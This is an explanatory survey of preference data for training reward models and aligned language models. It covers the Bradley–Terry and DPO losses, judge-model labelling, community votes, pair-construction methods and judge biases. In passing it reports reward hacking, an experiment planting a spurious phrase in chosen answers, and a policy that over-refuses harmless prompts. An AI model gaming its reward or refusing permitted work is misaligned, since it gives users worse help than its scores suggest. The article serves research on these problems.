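# Synthetic and community-derived preference data for training reward models and aligned language models

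## Preference pairs, reward models and the sources of labels

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Developers then usually train it to imitate example answers to prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). After both steps, the model can still give unhelpful, false or unsafe answers. Imitation can only partly fix this, because nobody can write down the single correct response for qualities such as tact or clarity. Comparing two responses is easier, so most developers add a stage in which the model learns from comparisons. This stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though the feedback now often comes from another model and some versions don't use reinforcement learning.

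The data for this stage consists of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred ("chosen") and the other not ("rejected"). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to answers from many models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, a small older model, answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

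The label records that choice but not the reason for it. GPT-4's answer was more accurate, but it was also longer and more cautious. Training on thousands of such pairs rewards whatever distinguishes chosen from rejected answers on average, including length. The label is also relative. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that both answers in a pair may be wrong, in which case the chosen one is only less wrong than the other.

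### From pairs to scores

A reward model turns pairs like this into a score for any answer. Developers usually build one from an existing language model: they remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. To train it they need a rule that links scores to choices. The standard rule comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

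$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1.0 gives 73%, and a gap of 3.0 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the labels in the data become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the label, averaged over all pairs:

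$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1+e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}}-r_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 2.5 and the other 1.5. The loss is about 0.31 if the label agrees with that order, and about 1.31 if the label wrongly marks the lower-scoring answer as chosen. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability the model gave to the opposite of the label. It is therefore about 0.27 for the correct label and 0.73 for the wrong one, which moves the scores in the opposite direction. At a gap of 3.0, the gradient from a wrong label is about twenty times as large as the gradient from a correct one.

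The effect of labelling errors depends largely on whether they are random or lean the same way. If 73 out of 100 labels for similar pairs favour A and the other 27 are random errors, the loss is lowest when A's reward is about 1.0 higher than B's. The random errors shrink this gap, but A still scores higher. Errors that consistently favour one kind of answer, such as the longer one, can change the order, and more data of the same kind won't correct it.

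Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities the formula gives, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself, and the pairs give no basis for comparing answers to different prompts. The formula also assumes that everyone who labelled the data has the same preferences. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences between annotators can bias the scores and produce a model that suits its intended users poorly.

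### What happens to the scores

The simplest use of a reward model, best-of-N, leaves the language model unchanged. A developer generates N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. This takes N times as much computation at every use, but a developer can also fine-tune the language model on the winning answers. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes this fine-tuning among several uses of reward models.

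Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method that uses the reward model to train the language model, known as the policy. The policy generates answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT model the policy started from. The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. A policy that drifts too far can produce bad answers that score well, a failure known as reward hacking.

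Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the same objective as PPO, reward minus penalty, and uses the fact that the best policy under that objective has a known form. For each answer, it takes the reference model's probability, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for $r$ gives the reward as $\beta$ times the logarithm of a ratio, the policy's probability for the answer over the reference model's, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Bradley–Terry needs only the gap between two rewards, so that term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy directly:

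$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the Bradley–Terry curve again. For example, with $\beta = 0.1$, training might make the chosen answer about 55 times as likely as it was under the reference model (a log-ratio of +4) and the rejected answer about 400 times less likely (−6). The bracket is then 10, the implied score gap is 1.0, and the loss is 0.31, as before. Ratios this large can come from small changes per word, because the probability of a long answer is a product over hundreds of words.

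Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger push when the policy currently ranks the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weighting. DPO and PPO differ in computing requirements and stability, but both learn from the same pairs, so a systematic flaw in the labels can affect the policy with either method.

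### Who wrote the answers and who ranked them

Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that in some domains a program can label preference pairs automatically, for example by checking a sum or whether a text follows an instruction to use only lowercase. Otherwise, a person or a system has to choose the preferred response, and there are three main options for who or what does so.

Hired annotators rank answers under written guidelines. A judge model is a language model that a developer prompts to pick the better of two answers or to score each one. The remaining labels come from communities, whose members vote. Members of Reddit and Stack Exchange vote posts up and down (forum votes). Visitors to Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena, enter a prompt and vote between the answers of two anonymous models (arena votes). Pairs that a model has ranked are synthetic preference data, and pairs based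 on votes are community-derived.

These names describe only the source of the ranking. The responses in each pair also come from one or two writers, which are chosen separately. This distinction is easy to miss because hired annotators mostly rank text generated by models, but the term "human preference data" suggests that people wrote it.

| Source of the label | Who ranks | Who usually wrote the answers |
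|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | Paid people following guidelines | Language models |
| Judge labels | A language model | Language models |
| Forum votes | Members of a forum | People |
| Arena votes | Users comparing answers to their own prompt | Language models |

Forum votes and arena votes both come from communities, but arena votes are closer to judge labels in that models, not people, write the text being compared.

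It matters who or what wrote the answers in a preference pair, because a reward model nearly always scores text from a language model. Lambert reports that preference data works best when the answers come from the policy itself or a closely related model, since phrasing differs between model families. Forum posts don't meet this condition because people write them. DPO has a similar problem, because the reference model might never have produced the answers in the pairs. When the SFT model behind a dataset is not available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the chosen answers before running DPO, which reduces the mismatch.

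An early experiment in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of pairing human writing with model writing. The researchers took pairs of Reddit comments, kept the higher-voted comment in each, and replaced the other with an imitation written by a language model with about three billion parameters. Reward models trained first on these mixed pairs later did significantly better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, than models trained first on the original human-only pairs, and somewhat better on a set of ranked summaries. The researchers suspected this was because both tests contain model-written text. Nobody ranked the mixed pairs, so the accuracy of their labels depends on a well-liked human comment being better than a model's imitation, which was a much safer assumption with a small model in 2021 than it would be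 today.

### How the alternatives to hired annotators arose

The mixed pairs were a side experiment in a larger effort to train reward models with fewer expensive human labels. Askell and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, expected to have only thousands or tens of thousands of high-quality comparisons for any one purpose. They therefore trained reward models first on public data that already contained human choices: 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange votes, 1.1 million from Reddit votes, and 1.4 million from Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism. When the final data had only 500 pairs, this first stage clearly helped models above roughly a billion parameters but did little for smaller ones. The benefit shrank with 5,000 pairs.

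The forum rankings transferred imperfectly. The extra training stage worked better, by about 5% on average at 500 pairs, when the researchers split each ranking into separate judgements of "good" and "bad". They suggest that a forum's order can differ a good deal from the order the final data calls for, so later training has to undo it. At this point in the research, votes were used for preliminary training before hired annotators' labels and did not replace them.

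In 2022 Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues published the method behind a public collection of Reddit preference pairs. The collection was available by March 2023, when Stevens (2023) described it in *Predicting Helpful Responses*. Its Hugging Face page, *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*, lists 385,000 pairs from 18 subreddits, all with human-written answers. In December 2022 Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which used a judge model instead of hired annotators to compare answers for harmlessness. Given a written principle, the model picked the less harmful of two answers, producing 182,831 comparisons. For helpfulness, the team kept 135,296 comparisons made by people.

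Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) then built *UltraFeedback* without any human ranking. They collected 63,967 prompts, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to score the answers. Four scored answers yield up to six pairs, for a total of 340,025. The largest human-ranked set in their comparison, Anthropic's helpfulness data, had 118,263. UltraFeedback became a standard training set for DPO.

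Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that synthetic data became workable only with GPT-4-class models. That seems about right for open projects, but it is too strong as a general claim because Constitutional AI came out before GPT-4 and relied on a weaker judge.

Cost explains much of the shift from human to model labels. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs $1 to $10 or more, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had estimated that model labels were more than ten times cheaper, and found that policies trained on them did about as well in summarisation and dialogue as policies trained on human labels. Annotation companies also have a minimum order that few universities or open-source groups can afford. Lambert writes that a small contract costs about $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks, and that much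 of the early data has to be discarded.

Labels from a judge model are also faster to revise than labels from people. Anthropic had instructed its earlier annotators to choose the more harmless answer, and Bai and colleagues believe this taught their models to dodge sensitive questions, since a refusal to engage is always harmless. With a judge model, developers can correct such a mistake by rewriting a principle and running the judge again, instead of giving people new instructions and collecting their labels again. The team reworded some principles when their model's answers became too preachy.

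Forum votes are also cheap, because people have already cast them for their own purposes and a developer pays only to collect and filter them. This let Askell and colleagues use millions of pairs in 2021, before any judge model was good enough to supply that many. But a developer can't choose which answers forum users vote on, whereas a judge model can compare any two answers, including ones the policy has just written.

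Lambert reports a rule of thumb from early debates that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic preference data has little noise but a lot of bias. If that is right, collecting more of the cheaper synthetic labels would not average away their main error. He adds that leading AI companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

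## How a judge model produces preference pairs

A developer who uses a judge model has to choose the prompts, the models that answer them, the wording of the question to the judge, and which labels to keep. In forum data, these are already fixed. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes these decisions in unusual detail. NVIDIA fine-tuned a chat model with only about 20,000 human-annotated examples and had models generate over 98% of the data.

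### From prompts to pairs

To get prompts, NVIDIA asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model, to list broad topics, then subtopics, then questions about each one. The model then rewrote the questions in more detail because the first versions were very short. NVIDIA mixed these with real prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. Answers to the real prompts got lower helpfulness scores on average, which suggests that real users ask harder questions than a model invents. NVIDIA removed potentially unsafe real prompts from the imitation stage but kept them for preference pairs, where the policy can learn from the contrast between a safe and an unsafe answer.

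An example prompt is "Can I freeze cooked rice?" The answers and all scores that follow are invented. Answer A is a yes with three sentences on how to cool, freeze and reheat the rice safely. Answer B has the same advice spread over six paragraphs. Answer C is just "Yes." Answer D is advice to leave the rice on the counter overnight before freezing it, which risks food poisoning.

Developers get varied answers by using several models, as in UltraFeedback, or by sampling one model several times. NVIDIA did both. It used several unfinished versions of its own model, and for some harder pairs it sampled every answer from the best version so that the answers were closer in quality. Bai and colleagues sampled both answers in each pair from the model they were about to train.

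The judge then receives instructions, sometimes a few solved examples, the prompt with two answers, and a closing line such as "Preferred Response=". Lee and colleagues tried instructions that simply asked which answer was better, and detailed rules like those given to human annotators. The detailed rules helped only on some tasks. Having the judge write out its reasoning before choosing improved its agreement with human labels more consistently.

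Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so developers usually ask twice, reversing the order the second time. Suppose the judge gives A a 70% chance of being better than B when A comes first, but only 40% when B comes first. Lee and colleagues would average the two and record 55%. NVIDIA would discard the pair because the winner changed. If the judge gives A a 95% chance of being better than D in one order and 91% in the other, both would keep the pair, and Lee and colleagues would record 93%.

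Comparing all four answers with each other in both orders takes twelve calls to the judge, while scoring each answer by itself takes four. Suppose A gets 8.5 out of 10, B gets 8.0, C gets 6.0 and D gets 3.0. The four answers form six possible pairs, and developers differ over which to use. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) turned UltraFeedback's scores into pairs by taking the top answer as chosen and picking the rejected one at random from the other three, so A would be paired with B, C or D with equal probability. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest and kept the pair only if the gap was at least 1.5, so A would be paired with D.

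This choice affects what a reward model can learn. Comparing A with D trains it to penalize dangerous advice, which is fairly easy to detect. Comparing A with B trains it to penalize padding, but a rule that requires a large gap removes this pair, along with other near-ties whose labels may be little better than guesses.

It is hard to tell from a reward model's accuracy whether the filtering worked, because accuracy barely falls when some labels are wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of Anthropic's human-labelled pairs. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of labels were wrong for a model with 86 million parameters and about 33% for one with two billion.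 When half the labels were wrong, and so carried no information, the scores still rose with the length of the answer, and more strongly than with clean labels.

### Ways of getting a label from a model

Bai and colleagues framed the comparison as a multiple-choice question. The judge model received a conversation, a written principle, and two answers marked (A) and (B), and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each letter. They wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. One principle was to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Varying the principle led to more robust reward models than using the same one throughout.

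The team used the judge's probabilities as labels. A hard label records only which answer won. A soft label keeps the probability $p$ that A is better, and the reward model's loss becomes a weighted average of the losses for the two possible outcomes:

$$\text{loss} = -p\,\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-p)\,\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

This loss is lowest when the score gap $r_A-r_B$ equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A label of 55% pulls the two scores towards a gap of 0.2, and a label of 93% towards a gap of 2.6. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels than with hard ones. They suspect this is because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time.

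Once a judge has written an argument for (A), it gives (A) a probability near 100%, even if the comparison was close. The team therefore clamped these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which limits the target gap to about 0.4. Without this limit, the policies learned to give more extreme responses.

Crowdworkers judged the policies trained this way more harmless than policies trained on human harmlessness labels, and the new policies almost never dodged a question. When overtrained, however, they added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers to hostile prompts.

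Lee and colleagues also took soft labels from a judge's probabilities and applied the method to helpfulness and summarisation as well as harmlessness. Human evaluators rated 88% of the resulting policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for a policy trained on human labels. The team also tried a version without pairs, in which the judge scores each new answer from 1 to 10 during policy training. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each. In summarisation, people preferred this policy to one trained on pairs from the same judge 60% of the time. One possible reason is that a reward model trained on the early policy's answers becomes outdated as the policy changes, while a judge that needs no training does not.

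In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scores each answer separately on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Later users can therefore decide how much each aspect counts. For example, someone worried about false claims can rank the answers by truthfulness alone, without paying for new labels.

Nectar, a dataset that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released in 2023, contains GPT-4's rankings of seven answers to each of about 183,000 prompts. Each ranking yields 21 pairs, for a total of about 3.8 million, but this number overstates the amount of evidence because one misjudged answer can corrupt up to six pairs. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart two neighbouring answers are, so a developer can't use it to remove near-ties by score gap.

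NVIDIA started with a prompted judge and later replaced it with a reward model. It trained this 340-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples that people had rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The model predicts all five ratings, and a weighted sum of the predictions gives a single score. NVIDIA found that training on ratings was better than training on pairs at separating real helpfulness from features such as length.

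NVIDIA justified the switch with RewardBench, a test of how often a judge or reward model picks the better of two answers. On the hardest chat pairs, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the prompted judge 54%, barely better than guessing. The size of this gap depends on the judge, since NVIDIA's own table lists Gemini 1.5 Pro, also a prompted judge, at 81% on the same pairs. The reward model's labels also depend on people more than the word "synthetic" suggests, because the model extrapolates from the 10,000 human-rated examples.

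A reward model's scores can also be useful during policy training. NVIDIA found that DPO, which uses only the order of the two answers, made rejected answers less likely even when they were good and only slightly worse than the chosen ones. It therefore added a method that trains the policy to match the size of the gap between the two answers' scores. After three rounds, the share of prompts on which the model followed every checkable formatting instruction rose from 62% to 80%.

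All of these methods make it difficult to find out why a particular answer won. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) have the model only fill in a form. The form records the topic of the prompt, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions, whether the answer is a refusal, and seven other attributes. Eight fixed rules turn the form into a verdict such as "justified refusal" or "harmful compliance", and the answer whose verdict ranks higher in a fixed order is chosen. Anyone can recompute the label without running the model again, although a mistake on the form still produces a wrong label. A policy trained on 465 of these pairs refused 85% of toxic prompts, but also 41% of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

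### How often judges agree with people

People often disagree about which answer is better, so even a perfect judge would not match every human label. Zheng and colleagues provided a baseline in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions with human votes on pairs of model answers. According to Lyu and Rahmani's summary, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, with both rates above 80% when ties were excluded.

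Figures from the following year are no higher. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement on MT-Bench of 79.1% for a newer version of GPT-4 and 77.8% for the open model Llama-3-70B-Instruct. On HelpSteer2, the human-rated dataset behind NVIDIA's reward model, Llama's agreement was only 65.5%. It dropped to 56.5% when a comparison counted only if Llama picked the right answer with the two answers shown in either order.

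Models trained on human labels don't agree with people much more often than judge models do. Pace and colleagues trained preference models with 11 billion parameters and tested them on human labels from the same datasets. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) did the same with much smaller models in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*.

| Model | Source of the human labels | Agreement |
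|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, early 2024 version (Wang and colleagues) | MT-Bench | 79.1% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct (Wang and colleagues) | MT-Bench | 77.8% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct (Wang and colleagues) | HelpSteer2 | 65.5% |
| 11-billion-parameter model trained on human labels (Pace and colleagues) | Reddit summaries | 72.5% |
| The same type of model (Pace and colleagues) | Anthropic, helpfulness | 66.9% |
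| The same type of model (Pace and colleagues) | Anthropic, harmlessness | 71.4% |
| 125-million-parameter model trained on human labels (Afzali and colleagues) | Anthropic, both | 63.8% |

The dataset seems to affect a judge's agreement rate at least as much as the model does. Llama's rate is 12 points lower on HelpSteer2 than on MT-Bench. On Anthropic's data, a model almost a hundred times smaller than Pace and colleagues' comes within 3 to 8 points of theirs. Some of those pairs are probably so close, or their labels so noisy, that no judge could do much better. A judge's agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate at which people agree on the same pairs.

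Agreement can also fall sharply on unusual text. Lyu and Rahmani cite Schwinn and colleagues, who found that judges of harmfulness did little better than chance on material from red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. Repeating the question doesn't reveal such failures. Lyu and Rahmani also cite Norman and colleagues, who found two judges that gave highly consistent verdicts when asked again but were severely biased by the position of the answers.

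### Making pairs that are easier to label

Judges make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality, so some researchers have tried to improve the pairs instead of the judge. Pace and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the policy and kept only the best and the worst, as chosen by a preference model, a method they call West-of-N (from "worst" and "best"). The preference model had been trained on existing pairs, and the new pairs needed no further labels from people or another judge.

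They also proved a lower bound on how often the labels are right. Let $P$ be the true probability that one answer is preferred to another and $\hat P$ the preference model's estimate, and assume that the estimate is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $b$ and $w$ be the best and worst answers according to the model, and $y$ and $y'$ any other two answers. With enough samples,

$$P(b\succ w)\;\ge\;\hat P(b\succ w)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;\hat P(y\succ y')-\varepsilon\;\ge\;P(y\succ y')-2\varepsilon$$

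The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because the model gave $b$ over $w$ the highest probability of any pair. If one response in some pair is certain to win, the right-hand side reaches $1-2\varepsilon$. In that case, with an error of at most 0.1, at least 80% of the labels would be correct.

The assumption is least plausible for the answers the method relies on, because picking the extremes out of many answers tends to select those that the preference model has scored wrongly. Pace and colleagues acknowledge this risk and report that the labels kept improving up to 64 samples, the largest number they tried.

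On Reddit summaries, adding West-of-N pairs to human-labelled data raised a reward model's accuracy on new human labels from 70.9% to 72.5%. Adding pairs of random answers labelled by the same preference model instead lowered it to 70.2%. West-of-N pairs helped about as much as, or more than, the same number of additional human-labelled pairs.

Part of this gain probably came from the fact that the policy generated every West-of-N answer, whereas the human-labelled pairs contained text it was unlikely to produce. A further experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers repeated the process with new answers from the trained policy, the reward model became less accurate on the old human-labelled pairs but better at picking good answers from the policy.

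RMBoost, a method from Shen and colleagues, chooses the preference label before the second answer is written. A model writes one answer, the program picks the label "more preferred" or "less preferred", and the model then rewrites its answer to fit that label, following a list of aspects such as coverage and accuracy. This should reduce labelling errors, since models are good at following an instruction to make a text better or worse. The disadvantage is that the rewritten answer may differ from anything the policy would write unprompted.

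A small Gemini reward model for question answering reached 56.3% accuracy when trained on pairs with judge labels, 61.3% with RMBoost pairs, and 63.7% with the original human-labelled pairs. Combining the human and RMBoost pairs gave 68.0%. RMBoost was therefore more useful as a supplement to human-labelled data than as a replacement, and the other datasets and reward models show a similar pattern. In one of those datasets, UltraFeedback, the "real" labels come from GPT-4, so results on it measure agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people.

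Removing the list of aspects lowered question-answering accuracy from 68.0% to 63.7%, while removing a final check by a judge lowered it by less than one point.

Wang and colleagues produce the worse answer by having a model change the user's instruction into a closely related one and then answer the new instruction as well as it can. If "Can I freeze cooked rice?" became "Can I freeze cooked pasta?", the response might be accurate and well written but would not answer the original question.

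The researchers used these pairs to train a better judge. A model wrote up to 15 judgements of each pair, and the researchers kept one that picked the intended winner, or dropped the pair if none did. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on these judgements and repeated the process. A larger version of Mixtral wrote the judgements for the first round, and the improved Llama wrote them for later rounds. After five rounds, Llama's score on RewardBench had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%, ahead of the 85.6% that the same model reached after training on 10,000 human-annotated examples. Its agreement with people improved less, from 65.5% to 71.0% on HelpSteer2 and from 77.8% to 78.9% on MT-Bench, where there was less room to improve.

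Afzali and colleagues leave the answers alone and give more weight to the labels that are most likely to be right. They train a small model on a portion of the human labels, use it to label the remaining pairs, and then run DPO with each pair's loss multiplied by a confidence weight:

$$C = 2\left(\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})-0.5\right)$$

A pair with a score gap of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.05, one with a gap of 1.0 gets 0.46, and one with a gap of 3.0 gets 0.91. Near-ties therefore hardly affect the policy, but no pair is removed. The researchers also tried keeping only the most confident labels. The best cut-off was 30% for two of the datasets and 40% for a third. Weighting beat filtering at these cut-offs, and it doesn't require developers to find the right cut-off for each new dataset.

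A policy trained with 20% of the human labels scored 70.3%, against 69.7% for one trained on all of them. The score is the share of prompts on which another reward model, rather than human judges, rated the policy's answer above the SFT model's. The difference is small and comes from a single training run. In a separate test, a small policy scored 69.9% with 30% of the labels and 71.9% with the full human data. The evidence supports the claim that confident labels from a weak model can be about as useful as human labels, but not that they are generally better.

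Removing low-confidence pairs may help only when a model supplied the labels. Pace and colleagues got better reward models by doing this, but they note that earlier researchers got worse ones from doing the same with human-labelled data. They suggest that a person's choice between two similar answers still contains some information about what people want, whereas a model's choice may add little beyond what it has already learned.

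### When reward models learn the edit

If all the rejected answers in a set of preference pairs were made with the same kind of deliberate edit, a reward model can score well by recognising the edit, without learning what makes an answer good. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), about a model that handles images as well as text, cites several earlier studies that found this problem. Reward models trained on deliberately inserted errors learned the patterns that distinguish edited from original answers and did poorly on other data. ByteDance Seed avoided such pairs for this reason.

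*RRM* (2024) shows that a reward model can learn to favour an irrelevant phrase even when only a small share of its training examples contain it. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers in a training set and to none of the rejected ones, so an answer with the phrase was almost certain to be the chosen one. They then added the phrase to the start of some new answers at random and had reward models select the best. An ordinary reward model favoured answers with the phrase even when they were poor. A model trained with the researchers' own method, which aims to remove such artefacts, was affected less.

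Extra synthetic pairs can also counteract the problem. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a method that adds pairs whose answers differ in a feature that affects quality, so that the reward model learns to respond to that feature, and pairs whose answers differ only superficially, so that it learns to ignore such differences. The resulting reward models beat strong alternatives on RewardBench and on a test designed to expose reliance on superficial features.

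Some synthetic pairs contain no obvious trace of how they were generated. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses generated pairs in which one answer meets a particular user's requirements and the other violates them. The two answers shared much of their wording, and paraphrasing the text left reward models' preferences largely unchanged. This is reassuring about the benchmark, but the test used existing reward models. The studies that ByteDance Seed cites concern reward models trained on synthetic pairs, and those models have much more opportunity to learn a shortcut.

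### What recent developers use, and what it costs

ByteDance Seed combines several sources of labels. Hired annotators compare several answers on a five-point scale, starting from the latest reward model's suggested ranking. This saves time and makes the labels more consistent, but the human labels are no longer fully independent of the model. For prompts with a known solution, the company samples several answers and has existing models check them. Correct answers in the required format rank first, wrong answers in that format second, and wrong answers in the wrong format last. All of these answers are unedited samples, so the reward model has no edits to detect.

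The company's reward model also works more like a judge than like the scoring models in the previous section. It takes two answers together, in both orders, and outputs which is better. ByteDance Seed found this more robust than a Bradley–Terry reward model. For maths problems and some visual tasks, the company uses no preference labels and instead rewards the policy when a program confirms the answer. In 2024, NVIDIA had similarly used correct solutions or short programs to rank answers wherever it could, and a model's judgement for the rest.

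Labels from a judge model cost far less than human labels. By Lambert's estimates, a judge such as GPT-4o could label every pair in UltraFeedback twice, once in each order, for under $6,800, while one human label per pair would cost between $340,000 and $3.4 million.

Methods that aim for cleaner pairs use more computation. RMBoost needs about 30% more tokens than an earlier method that generates good and bad answers from two opposite prompts. West-of-N generates 64 answers for every pair it keeps. Judging each answer against every other would take 2,016 comparisons, so Pace and colleagues run a tournament, which can find the best and worst answers with fewer than 100.

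Afzali and colleagues' labelling models are small enough to train in about 40 minutes, and they cost very little to run. The main expense is the human data they learn from. Twenty per cent of Anthropic's dataset is about 34,000 comparisons, which would cost at least $34,000 at Lambert's prices.

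## Biases that pass from the judge into the trained model

If a judge model is biased towards one kind of answer, that bias affects every pair it labels. Researchers have found that judges respond to an answer's position in the prompt, its length, how neatly it is formatted, whether the judge wrote it, and any description of its author.

### Position, length and formatting

Researchers measure position bias by showing a judge every pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge picks the first-shown answer 50% of the time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench this way in March and April 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro deviated from 50% by 0.2 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4, but Gemini 2.5 Flash deviated by 12.5 and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Frontier models generally did better, though GPT-5.4 deviated by 8.3. The tests ran with the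 models' built-in reasoning switched off, so the figures may differ in normal use.

An average over a whole benchmark can hide a strong bias on close pairs. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 15 judges on answers of known quality. Each answer combined true and false statements about a factual question, and its quality was the number of true statements minus false ones. About half the answers also contained elaboration, meaning authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. The judges compared the answers in both orders, and the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model with extra terms for position and elaboration. The first two columns of figures below convert those terms into percentages for two equally good answers. Five of the 30 answers were fully correct, and the last column shows the share of those five that reached the judge's top five.

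| Judge | Picks the elaborated answer | Picks the first answer | Best answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 59% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73% | 30% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 73% | 8% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 51% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 81% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53% | 72% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 80% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 deviated by only 1.5 points on MT-Bench, but here the fit implies that it picks the first of two equally good answers about four times out of five. The two results probably differ because many MT-Bench pairs contain a clearly better answer, which the model picks in either position. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also describes position bias as strongest when the answers are close in quality. The figures for the newest models come from one to three sets of answers each, so they are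 rough.

Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly neutral in Xu and colleagues' test, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, it changed its verdict on 908 pairs when the order changed. It picked whichever summary came second both times in 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first both times in only one.

Position bias is fairly easy to keep out of training data. Most reward models score each answer separately, without its position as an input, so the bias only adds noise if the order is random. It becomes a consistent error if, for example, a developer always shows the judge one model's answers first. Discarding pairs whose winner changes with the order, as NVIDIA did, prevents this but loses data. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the median judge's choice changed with the order on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs in JudgeBench, a harder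 test with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's choice changed on 38% of JudgeBench pairs.

Estimates of length bias disagree more. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the judge's verdict, and concluded that the problem has shrunk substantially since 2023. The highest correlation, 0.010, was for GPT-4o-mini. But when Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content, it always picked the more elaborate answer, and it also always picked the one with markdown formatting. It did penalize obvious filler. Judges therefore seem to reward apparent substance more than length itself, which a correlation with word count can miss. Norman and colleagues also used only one judging prompt and warn against generalizing from it.

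Showing the answers in both orders does nothing about elaboration. In Xu and colleagues' test, judges found 61% of the best answers with or without it. The obvious alternative is to estimate the judge's taste for elaboration from its verdicts and subtract it, but the verdicts don't contain the necessary information. In the fitted model, the probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$, leaving out position, is

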